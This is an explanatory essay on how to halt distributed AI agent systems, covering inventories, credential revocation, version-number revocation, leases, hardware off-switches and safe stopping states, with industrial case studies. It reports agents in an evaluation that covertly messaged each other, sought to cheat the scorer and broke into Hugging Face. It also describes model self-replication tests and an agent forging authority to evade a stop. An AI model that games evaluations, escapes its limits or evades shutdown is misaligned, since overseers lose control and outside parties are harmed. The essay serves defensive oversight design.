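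Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for one framework, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval request ran during the pause, but none of the 331 independent actions scheduled for later steps did. The gap is therefore limited to actions scheduled alongside the request, and it did not appear on a benchmark of more natural tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time. If a run is cancelled, at most the action in progress goes through. That is tolerable when the action involves bolts, but much less so when it transfers the company's cash.

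### What a controller needs in order to reach everything

The controller needs a list of every running agent, with its location and credentials. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises IT staff to make such a list and divide it into small groups that existing cloud controls can manage. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, wants each agent to have an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. If an agent uses the purchasing manager's login, nobody can tell its actions from hers in the logs or revoke its access without locking her out too.

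A list of workers is not enough to stop every agent if workers can start other agents. Suppose each of the 40 workers starts three sub-agents, and each of those starts two more. The system then has 40 + 120 + 240 = 400 agents, and the list contains a tenth of them. Killing the workers does not necessarily kill the rest, since on many operating systems a program keeps running after the program that started it exits.

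The controller therefore also needs a record of *lineage*, meaning which agent started which. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that overseers of future markets where many AI agents trade and delegate work to one another must be able to stop distributed computation as well as single agents. To do this, they must reliably track every sub-process an agent has started or delegated. Under the proposal, every agent, including those created by other agents, has a registered identity tied to a legal owner. This is plausible inside a closed market that admits only registered agents, but an ordinary company has to get the same result from software it did not design for the purpose.

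For the record to be useful in an emergency, the program that starts an agent should write the entry before the agent runs, because an agent left to register after it starts may never do so. The controller also has to block new starts before reading the list. Otherwise, if the system starts ten agents a minute and the engineer needs three minutes to work through the list, about 30 agents that were not on it will be running by the end.

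The company can estimate how many agents are missing from its inventory by comparing it with another source, such as the gateways' logs. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the inventory contains 400 agents, the logs show 380, and 342 appear in both. The inventory then contains 90% of the agents in the logs. If it also contains 90% of all agents, the total is about 444. The two sources together contain only 438, so about six agents are in neither. The real number is probably higher, because an agent that somebody set up informally is likely to be missing from both.

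Revoking credentials can stop agents that no list contains. If a sub-agent's credential is valid only while its parent's is, revoking the 40 workers' credentials disables all 400 agents, along with any unlisted ones that got their access through a worker. This fails if a service exchanges the credential for something that lasts longer. For example, many websites check a password once and then keep the user logged in for hours, so a worker that logged in this morning may stay logged in after the engineer changes the password. Sherlock also recommends credentials that expire, which limits how long such leftover access can last.

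Restarts are a problem because reliable software is designed to replace workers that stop, including those the engineer stops on purpose. An orchestrator compares the number of workers running with the number intended and starts more if any are missing. The engineer has to set the intended number to zero before he kills anything, and do the same in every cloud service that restarts workers this way. The Indian Express (2026) lists backup systems that preserve workloads through an outage among the reasons nobody can halt a large AI system by pulling one plug. Data backups can also cause trouble, because if the company stops the system on Wednesday and later restores it from Tuesday night's copy, the tasks it cancelled on Wednesday return to the queue.

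Deliberately restarting a system is also risky, and Tomašev and colleagues want a safe procedure for it in case the stop was a mistake. In both versions of LangGraph that Khan tested, resuming after an approval reran the interrupted step from its beginning, so a payment made earlier in that step went out a second time. Three other frameworks avoided this by keeping a record of completed work. A manager who knows that a restart may duplicate payments has a reason to delay stopping the system.

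Agents outside the company are the hardest to reach, because their owners hold the inventory. The supplier's agent may have passed part of a job to a freight company's agent, which may have passed it on again. If each of three companies in such a chain has a 95% chance of relaying a stop order, the order reaches the end about 86% of the time. Developers can design agents to pass a shutdown on to whatever they have started, but the manufacturer cannot make another company use such agents unless a contract requires it.

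### Stopping by version number

A controller can make agents' work worthless instead of tracking down every agent. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes RETIRE, a system built at the chip company NVIDIA for servers that run language models. The paper's example is a coding agent whose user changes her mind halfway through a task. The server should drop the old plan at once, even though parts of it may be waiting in buffers or still running on a chip.

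RETIRE gives each attempt at a task a version number. It separates an attempt's *authority*, its permission to publish output or change stored state, from the resources the attempt occupies. When the user changes the plan, the server raises the version number, and the old attempt loses its authority immediately, even if it takes longer to finish and free its memory. The server checks the number at several points, the last just before delivery.

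Applied to the purchasing system, which is running under version 7 when the bearings start to arrive, the procedure would go like this:

1. The manager orders a stop, and a control service raises the shared number to 8. No worker can write to that service.
2. The payment, email and delegation gateways receive the new number and refuse any request that carries a 7. A worker on the second cloud that never heard of the stop can still compose an order, but it cannot send it.
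3. Tasks in the queue carry a 7 as well, so the gateways reject whatever they produce on Thursday. The same happens to a worker that the orchestrator restarts with its old settings.
4. When the supplier's agent returns a result for a version 7 job, the company discards it. If the agent has already bought the parts, somebody has to cancel the purchase.
5. Once people have found the fault, they start new workers under version 8 and reissue the tasks they still want. If they want the system to stay off, they give nobody an 8.

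The main benefit is that the stop now has to reach only three gateways, however many agents there are. It also handles copies, restarts and queued tasks in the same way, so it covers any that the engineer has overlooked.

In 18 trials, Zhang and colleagues found that a standard server delivered 170 *tokens* (the word fragments a model produces one at a time) after the request for them had been cancelled. They then replayed two minutes of interruptions recorded from real coding agents. With ordinary cancellation, as many as 22 abandoned attempts ran at once and the server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens, but with version numbers it delivered none. Checking the version numbers slowed text generation by about 1%, and when the old and new plans had much in common, the new one started about 17% sooner.

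RETIRE is designed to make servers faster, and its evaluation does not include an agent that tries to keep its authority. Such an agent might forge the number on its orders by writing 8. A stop built on this principle therefore needs a number that agents cannot forge, such as one that the control service signs cryptographically and gives only to workers it has approved. Zhang and colleagues also leave actions in the outside world to the software around the model, so their trials do not test whether the method extends to payments.

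Khan built something closer to that step, a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. It holds actions during a pause, blocks those from a cancelled run, and detects repeated actions. It blocked every violation found in the six frameworks, provided no action bypassed it.

### How the odds change with the number of agents

Suppose the manufacturer sends the stop to each agent separately, and each receives it with probability 0.99, independently of the others. For 40 workers, the chance that all receive it is again about 67%. For 1,200 agents, the chance is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 6 in a million, and on average 12 agents keep running. For a 95% chance of stopping all 1,200, each agent's probability of missing the stop must be no higher than about 1 in 23,000.

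| How the company stops the system | Chance of stopping all of 40 | Chance of stopping all of 1,200 | What carries on if the stop fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message to each agent, 99% reliable | 67% | 0.0006% | Usually one or two of 40, about 12 of 1,200 |
| The same message sent twice, with independent misses | 99.6% | 89% | Usually a single agent |
| One gateway that all agents need, 99% reliable | 99% | 99% | Everything |
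| Three gateways that all have to close, each 99% reliable | 97% | 97% | Whatever can use the open gateway |

For 40 workers, separate messages and a single gateway both leave an average of 0.4 workers running. The messages often miss one worker, while the gateway rarely fails but leaves all 40 running when it does. If harm grows in proportion to the number of workers still running, the company has little reason to prefer either method. If one remaining worker can do most of the damage, by emptying an account or copying itself, the gateway is far better. Using both is better still. There is a 33% chance that at least one worker misses its message and a 1% chance that the gateway stays open, so if these failures are independent, the chance that any worker keeps running is about 0.33%.

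In practice, failures are seldom independent. If all the messages travel through one service and it goes down, no worker receives anything, so separate messages can fail all at once, just as a gateway can. A faulty inventory can also make repeated messages fail together. Sending a message twice helps when the network occasionally drops one, but an agent missing from the inventory won't receive the message however many times it is sent.

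A worker that escapes a stop matters more if it can copy itself. Suppose one escapes and the population then doubles every ten minutes, which is an invented and rather fast rate. After *t* minutes there are 2 to the power *t*/10 workers, so the population is back at 40 after 10 × log₂ 40, or about 53 minutes. A controller can keep sweeping, but if each sweep catches a random 99% of the workers, the population shrinks only if the sweeps are less than about 66 minutes apart. At 80% coverage the limit is about 23 minutes, and at 50% it is ten.

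Limiting how quickly new agents are created is probably easier than sweeping faster. Tomašev and colleagues suggest an automatic quarantine when an agent creates new agents at an unusual rate. If the manufacturer's clouds allow the purchasing system only four new workers an hour, a single remaining worker would need almost ten hours to bring the total back to 40, and someone would probably have come to work by then.

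### When no inventory can exist

A limit on new agents works only on machines that the company controls. Coverage is hardest when anyone can download a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The developer does not know who has a copy. It can remove the file from its website, but this only prevents new downloads from there and does not affect existing copies. Raising a version number would not stop those copies either, because they do not go through a gateway that checks it.

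Each owner of a machine can still stop the copy that runs on it. For a model with released weights, this is the only way to stop it, so stopping every copy depends on thousands of owners who may disagree about whether to do so. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, a company that helps firms see what agents are doing, tells IT Brew that a universal switch is close to impossible and compares it to shutting down the whole internet. He advises IT teams to control their own agents and keep other people's out.

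Copies would be harder to reach if they ran on machines whose owners did not know about them. A model would have to break into computers and install itself there, and until recently there was little evidence that models could do this. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the security lab Palisade Research reports tests in which models had to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, and from 0% with OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread through a chain of four machines on three continents without human help after the first instruction.

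These were easy conditions. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the defences were weak, the researchers told the agents which machines to attack, and the closed models copied another model's weights instead of their own. Each copy took about 50 minutes. If every copy made another at that pace, one would become 40 in about four and a half hours. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, who compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects even moderate monitoring to change the outcome. He adds that somebody would probably notice a 100-gigabyte model crossing a company network each time an agent took over a machine.

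O'Reilly's objection is strong for company networks and large models, but much weaker for small models on household devices. A model with 9 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and hardly anybody monitors a television box. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) at Anthropic found that a model of that size got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from these tests.

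Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They think such a replicator would take days to double instead of minutes. At three days per doubling, one copy would need about two months to become a million. People would have time to respond but no central point at which to intervene.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more doubtful, calling the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. Of the two 2025 studies it weighs, one found weak evidence for the ability and the other found weak evidence against it. Neither showed a model sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection. The negative finding came from RepliBench, a set of tests by the British government's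 AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that examines the component tasks of replication separately. Failure on a necessary component is good evidence that a model cannot replicate, but success on every component would not show that it can. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about catastrophes generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, arguing that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole chain.

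The 2025 studies tested older models, and Palisade's figures suggest that a year makes a large difference. Current models can probably copy themselves between poorly defended machines when told to. No one has shown that they can keep doing so while the machines' owners are trying to remove them, which is the ability that would defeat a stop.

### Stopping a system that is already everywhere

Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little research addresses what to do once an AI system operates outside human control. One exception is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. It assumes the worst case, in which an AI system has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe, and considers three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice.

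The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid did not. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

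Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate, but existing copies would keep running on their own machines. The shutdown would probably be incomplete because the network has so many redundant connections, and hospitals and banks also depend on the internet. The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer considers this speculative, since such programs might not work and might get out of control. None of the measures is likely to be reliable, and he concludes that governments should plan together in advance and, above all, prevent the situation from arising.

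Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres or separating networks, so its conclusion does not apply to stopping AI systems in general. For most present systems, those local measures are the ones that matter. The most capable closed models need expensive hardware in locations known to their operators, and an agent built on one of them stops producing new actions when the provider closes its account. All the machines in the purchasing system belong to companies that the manufacturer can telephone. An engineer can solve the system's problems with queues, sub-agents and restarts by keeping records and taking some care.

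This reply depends on the copies staying where they are, which a developer can no longer ensure after publishing the weights. Even if the model is harmless when it is released, other people can train it further or connect it to better tools, and the developer cannot recall it if it later proves dangerous.

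## Stopping in time and when contact is lost

A stop that reaches every agent can still come too late. The controller has to notice the fault, decide to act, get the order to the stop point and wait for the activity to end, all before the harm becomes unacceptable:

time to detect + decide + transmit + halt < time to unacceptable harm

Suppose a fault makes the manufacturer's workers send ten payments a minute for bearings, instead of the usual four. The purchasing manager notices after four minutes and spends six more finding out whether the fault is real. Her order to stop takes another minute to reach the payment gateway, which closes at once. In those 11 minutes, 110 payments have gone out. If each is worth €2,000 and the company can absorb a loss of €100,000, it reached that limit after five minutes, six minutes before the gateway closed.

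Better equipment that cut the transmission time to a second would prevent only about ten payments, while letting her close the gateway before investigating would prevent 60.

The company can also give the manager more time by limiting how fast payments go out. No rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, as Perez notes, so railway regulators set speed limits and minimum distances between trains. If the payment gateway passes at most four payments a minute, the fiftieth goes out after twelve and a half minutes at the earliest, so the manager's eleven minutes are enough to stop it.

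### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it took 45 minutes to stop one program. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had put new code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on, so the eighth server ran the old function. That function no longer kept track of how many shares it had already traded, so the server went on sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. The program produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

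The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Staff seem to have spent much of the time after that working out what to do. Knight had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to behave like the eighth.

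The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, or nearly $150 million per minute. At that average rate, an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. This slightly overstates the case for an automatic stop, because the account also held positions from other sources, and so low a limit might have halted trading on ordinary days. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

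### Why nobody can guarantee that a stop order arrived

The purchasing manager's order took a minute to arrive, and some orders are lost altogether. She can ask the gateway to confirm, but if no confirmation comes, she cannot tell whether the order or the confirmation was lost, so she does not know whether payments are still going out.

Computer scientists call the underlying difficulty the *two generals problem*, after a story that Jim Gray told in 1978. Two armies on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. Their generals can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture in the valley. The first general proposes to attack at dawn, but he won't move until he knows that the second has agreed. The second sends his agreement, but he won't move until he knows that it arrived. If the first general sends a confirmation, he has the same problem,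 because he doesn't know whether it arrived.

No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. If some exchange did guarantee one, there would be a shortest exchange that did. The enemy might capture the messenger carrying its last message. The sender wouldn't know, so he would attack anyway, and the other general would have to attack too, without having received the message. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, so it could not have been the shortest.

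The manufacturer faces this problem if human buyers must take over exactly when the workers stop. The company orders everything twice if the buyers start too early, and nothing if they wait for a confirmation that never arrives. Sending the message repeatedly makes it more likely that one gets through, but none will if an excavator has cut the cable.

A missing confirmation can also make people do something dangerous. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train at Holland Park station pulled the alarm, which worked as designed. Nobody told them it had got through, according to Perez, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

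### Permission that runs out

The controller can avoid relying on a stop message by giving the system a *lease*, which is permission to operate that expires unless the controller renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton used leases in 1989 for computers that might lose contact while holding copies of a shared file. If the payment gateway has a five-minute lease and renewals stop, the gateway closes by itself. Five minutes after the last renewal, the manager knows without confirmation that payments have ended, and she can send in the human buyers.

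At ten payments a minute, at most 50 payments then go out after contact is lost, if the link fails just after a renewal. Without a lease, there is no upper limit. But a lease does not help the manager notice a fault or decide what to do about it, since the control service keeps renewing the lease until she tells it to stop. If she takes ten minutes to notice and decide, and the link fails just then, up to 150 payments go out in all.

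The gateway has to enforce the expiry, because if a worker enforces its own lease, stopping still depends on the worker following an instruction. If a renewal spends two minutes in transit and the gateway starts a fresh five minutes when it arrives, the gateway stays open two minutes past the expiry the manager calculated. The gateway should therefore count from when it requested the renewal, using a clock that no worker can set back.

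Any outage longer than the lease also halts healthy work. Suppose the link fails 50 times a year, for two minutes on average, and outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are much more common than long ones.

| Length of lease | Most payments after contact is lost | Needless halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | About 30 a year |
| 5 minutes | 50 | About 4 a year |
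| 15 minutes | 150 | About one in 36 years |

The bottom row is too optimistic for a real company, where a flood in the server room can cut the link for days. The manufacturer could also set a different lease length for each activity, such as five minutes for payments and a day for comparing catalogue prices.

### When a check gets no answer

The gateway could instead check a control service before every payment to see whether a stop is in force. The company then has to decide what the gateway does when the service doesn't respond. If the gateway blocks the payment, a crash of the control service halts purchasing. If it allows the payment, the factory can keep buying supplies, but the stop works only while the gateway can reach the control service.

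Web browsers show how badly the permissive choice can turn out. A website proves its identity with a *certificate*, a file signed by a company called a certificate authority. If somebody steals the certificate's secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate, and browsers can check with the authority whether it is still valid. The authorities' servers were sometimes slow or down, and the login pages of hotel networks often blocked the check, so browser makers had their browsers accept the certificate if the server didn't respond.

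A thief who wants to impersonate the website usually has to intercept its visitors' traffic, and anyone who can do that can also discard the authority's answer. In 2012 Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, and Chrome stopped making it for most certificates. The authorities still had the right to revoke certificates, but doing so did little to stop thieves from using them.

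Browser makers have since restored some of this power by sending browsers lists of revoked certificates in advance. The industry is also shortening the maximum life of a public website's certificate, from 398 days before March 2026 to 47 days by March 2029, which is still long for a lease.

Railways adopted the strict default more than a century ago. If a train broke down, its guard walked back along the line and clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver who set off a charge and then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal. In many chemical plants, a loss of power or signal similarly moves the process towards a safe condition. In 2017 this default exposed an attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant. Intruders had put malicious software, later named Triton, into the plant's safety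 controllers, and investigators found it only because it accidentally caused the controllers to shut the plant down. Under a permissive default, the plant might have kept running without a working safety system.

The permissive default is still right for some equipment. Nobody wants a ventilator that stops whenever the hospital's network does.

### Leases built into chips

A government that wants to stop an AI system on smuggled chips has an especially poor link to them, since it may not know where they are. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that no one can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. Petrie instead proposes building leases into the hardware. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling something the chip needs, such as data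 routing.

1. When the chip powers up, each block has a usage allowance of zero, and the function it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises its use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block verifies the signature and raises its allowance. The owner cannot use the licence again, because the block's next request contains a different number.
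4. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block halts the function again.

Attackers would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits around them, whereas they usually need to find only one flaw. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The allowance counts operations rather than minutes, so an idle chip does not use it up. Licences can last for days, so that a broken connection does not halt legitimate work and owners can carry licences to the chips by hand. An authoriser who refuses to renew a licence may therefore wait days for the chip to stop. That delay is acceptable for smuggled chips, but if an agent is emptying bank accounts, somebody needs a faster way to stop it. The signing keys are another weakness, because a thief could use them to license any chip,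 and losing every copy would disable all the chips for good. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to sign.

Most of this has not been built. Engineers have made compact circuits that generate random numbers and check signatures, but the chip with thousands of security blocks is still a proposal. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version in firmware, the software built into a chip. It estimates that existing chips could support licences within a year if they have three fairly common security features, and public documents suggest that the H100 has them. Someone able to tamper with the hardware could defeat this version. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder design, in which a chip whose licence has expired may keep running at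 reduced capacity. All of these schemes need the manufacturers' cooperation, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says would probably require regulation or a treaty.

### When an immediate stop is unsafe

Stopping a machine as fast as possible can be dangerous. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

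- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

The standard permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Category 1 can be quicker than category 0, because a heavy drum may coast for minutes without power, while its motor could brake it in seconds.

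In the purchasing system, closing the gateways without warning resembles category 0. Giving the workers half a minute to finish their current step first resembles category 1 and, at ten payments a minute, allows up to five more. Pausing the workers while they keep their credentials resembles category 2, and is safe only if nothing in the system can undo the pause.

Chemical plants need a whole sequence of steps, which engineers design in advance and back up with several layers of protection. Perez describes operators who respond to alarms, an automatic system that closes valves when a measurement crosses a threshold, and relief valves and containment in case both fail. The manufacturer also needs a sequence, but a simpler one. It should block new tasks first, then payments, and email last, because it needs email to cancel orders.

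The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 stopped a faulty automatic system but could not save the aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX that took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) records that a sensor began giving false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air soon after take-off. MCAS, software that lowers the nose when that angle seems too steep, then twice moved the *stabiliser*, a horizontal surface at the tail. The cockpit transcript, as summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, suggests that the crew switched off the stabiliser's motor at 05:40:37. Six seconds later the flight recorder registered a third automatic command, but the stabiliser did not move.

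But the pilots had moved the stabiliser only part of the way back before they switched off its motor, so it was still forcing the nose down. They could now move it only with a hand wheel, and both pilots strained at the wheel without success. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that investigators had concluded nobody could turn the wheel above 220 knots with the stabiliser so far out of position. The crew turned the motor back on, the software lowered the nose again, and within a minute the aircraft hit the ground, killing all 157 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board disputed some of the Ethiopian findings and argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even if that is right, switching off the motor removed the easiest way to move the stabiliser back. A company makes the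 same mistake if stopping its AI system revokes the only credential that can cancel orders.

### A safe state for a half-finished task

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, does not define that state. A reasonable definition is a state in which people can leave the system indefinitely without further harm, and from which they can resume or undo the work.

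"Indefinitely" is a demanding condition, because a stop can depend on something that is later shut down. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters sensibly shut it down. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and 47 people died. Similarly, if workers stay paused only while the orchestrator holds them back, an engineer who shuts down the orchestrator as an extra precaution may restart them.

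The order of a task's steps affects what an abrupt stop leaves behind, so a designer should put the step that is hardest to reverse last. If a worker places a cancellable order before paying, a stop may leave an unpaid order rather than a payment with no order. The supplier will soon ask for the missing payment. This approach also works for tasks that seem unsafe to stop partway, such as moving supplier records to a new database. The worker can copy and check all the records while the company still uses the old database, then switch over in a single step.

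On many modern trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. An agent can likewise continue to its next safe point, provided something outside the agent enforces a deadline. A clean halt can take as long as the agent's longest step. An agent whose steps take ten seconds can stop within ten seconds, but one that spends an hour on a single negotiation may need the full hour. People also need a record, kept outside the agent, of which steps it completed, so that they can tell, for example, whether an order has been paid.

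### Automatic stops and false alarms

No person could have stopped Knight's program within a second, so very fast systems need automatic stops. The manufacturer's payment gateway could count payments in each five-minute period and close when the count exceeds a limit. Normal traffic averages 20 payments per period. With a limit of 30, at most about 47 payments would go out during the bearings fault, compared with 110 when everyone waited for the manager. But if ordinary payments arrive at random, about 1.3% of normal periods would also exceed the limit, causing nearly four false alarms a day. Raising the limit to 40 would let up to 73 faulty payments go out but reduce false alarms to about one every four and a half months.

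Suppose the fault occurs once a year and each false alarm costs €500 in delays. The limit of 30 saves up to €126,000 by stopping the fault early, but its roughly 1,400 false alarms cost about €700,000. The limit of 40 saves up to €74,000, and its false alarms cost about €1,300. The limit of 30 is therefore much worse for the company, although it lets fewer faulty payments through.

Frequent false alarms also make people slower to believe a real one. At DuPont's La Porte plant in 2014, alarms indicated high pressure, but the operators blamed a common, long-standing problem. The actual cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Needless stops can also be deliberate. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

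The manufacturer could reduce the cost of each false alarm rather than the number of them. The gateway could hold suspicious payments and call someone to release or cancel them, while the workers carry on with everything else. If a false alarm then cost €25 instead of €500, the limit of 30 would be slightly better, with a net saving of about €90,000 a year against €74,000. But a person who has to release harmless payments four times a day may soon start releasing them without checking.

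## Knowing that something must be stopped, and what

A limit on the number of payments catches only faults that change that number. If the purchasing workers start buying the wrong grade of steel at their usual pace, the payment gateway detects nothing unusual. The manager could halt the system within a minute, but she has no reason to until parts begin to crack and she learns of the fault.

### Sensing, deciding and intervening

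*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working *control loop* with three functions: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. A stop is an intervention, so it is useless to a controller whose sensing or decision-making has failed. Sensing can fail because an indicator lags, measures too coarsely or breaks down, and decision-making can fail because people freeze or follow a rigid rule.

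To stop a distributed AI system, a controller has to notice the harm, trace it to a system, and have enough evidence to act. A warehouse clerk who has no room for a delivery of bearings has noticed harm, but she can't tell whether the orders came from the purchasing system, a human buyer or the supplier's agent. If the manager guesses wrong, she may halt 40 healthy workers while the bearings keep coming. Even if the manager traces the orders correctly, she may not know whether they result from a fault or from a big contract the sales department has just won.

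How much evidence is enough depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, L the loss from waiting until she is sure, and C the cost of a needless stop. On average, waiting costs p × L and stopping at once costs (1 − p) × C, so she should stop at once if

p > C / (C + L)

In the bearings example, she spent six minutes finding out whether the fault was real, and 60 payments of €2,000 went out in that time, so L is €120,000. If a needless stop costs €500, she should stop as soon as she thinks the chance of a real fault is above 0.4%. If a needless stop idles the factory and costs €50,000, the threshold rises to about 29%. Few people would feel entitled to halt a system over a 0.4% chance of a fault, so a company that wants prompt stops has to keep the cost of stopping low and tell its staff to expect false alarms.

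### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the automatic scorer so that they could cheat it.

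OpenAI had noticed trouble two weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal software service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity brought the service down. Responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

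On 27 June, OpenAI's staff noticed the activity and traced it to its source, but misjudged how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. Agents in a hacking test are likely to set off security alarms, so the staff had an obvious innocent explanation for the alerts. METR and Redwood did not examine how OpenAI responded, so this account of the alerts relies on OpenAI's own statements.

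The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. Hugging Face detected it and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, without knowing who was running them. It is unclear how much of the attack this stopped. METR found that many of the agents, including every central coordinator it had identified, had already ended their runs at about the same moment early on 12 July. It could not establish why, so the attack may have lost much of its force without anyone deciding to stop it.

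Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems. About five and a half hours later, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs, though they still had no reason to connect the activity with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face said that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI thus learned, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were probably the attackers.

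Stopping everything connected with the attack took another nine days. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 places where the agents had exchanged messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had overlooked because that version handled little traffic.

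During the attack, one company had authority over the agents and another knew about the harm. A better stop button at either company would have made little difference, because nobody had matched the victim's evidence with the operator's. An operator that records which outside services its agents contact can search those records when someone announces an attack. OpenAI describes no such search on 17 July. Labelling the agents' traffic with the operator's name would also help victims, but not if the agents use stolen credentials and go through other people's servers, as these did.

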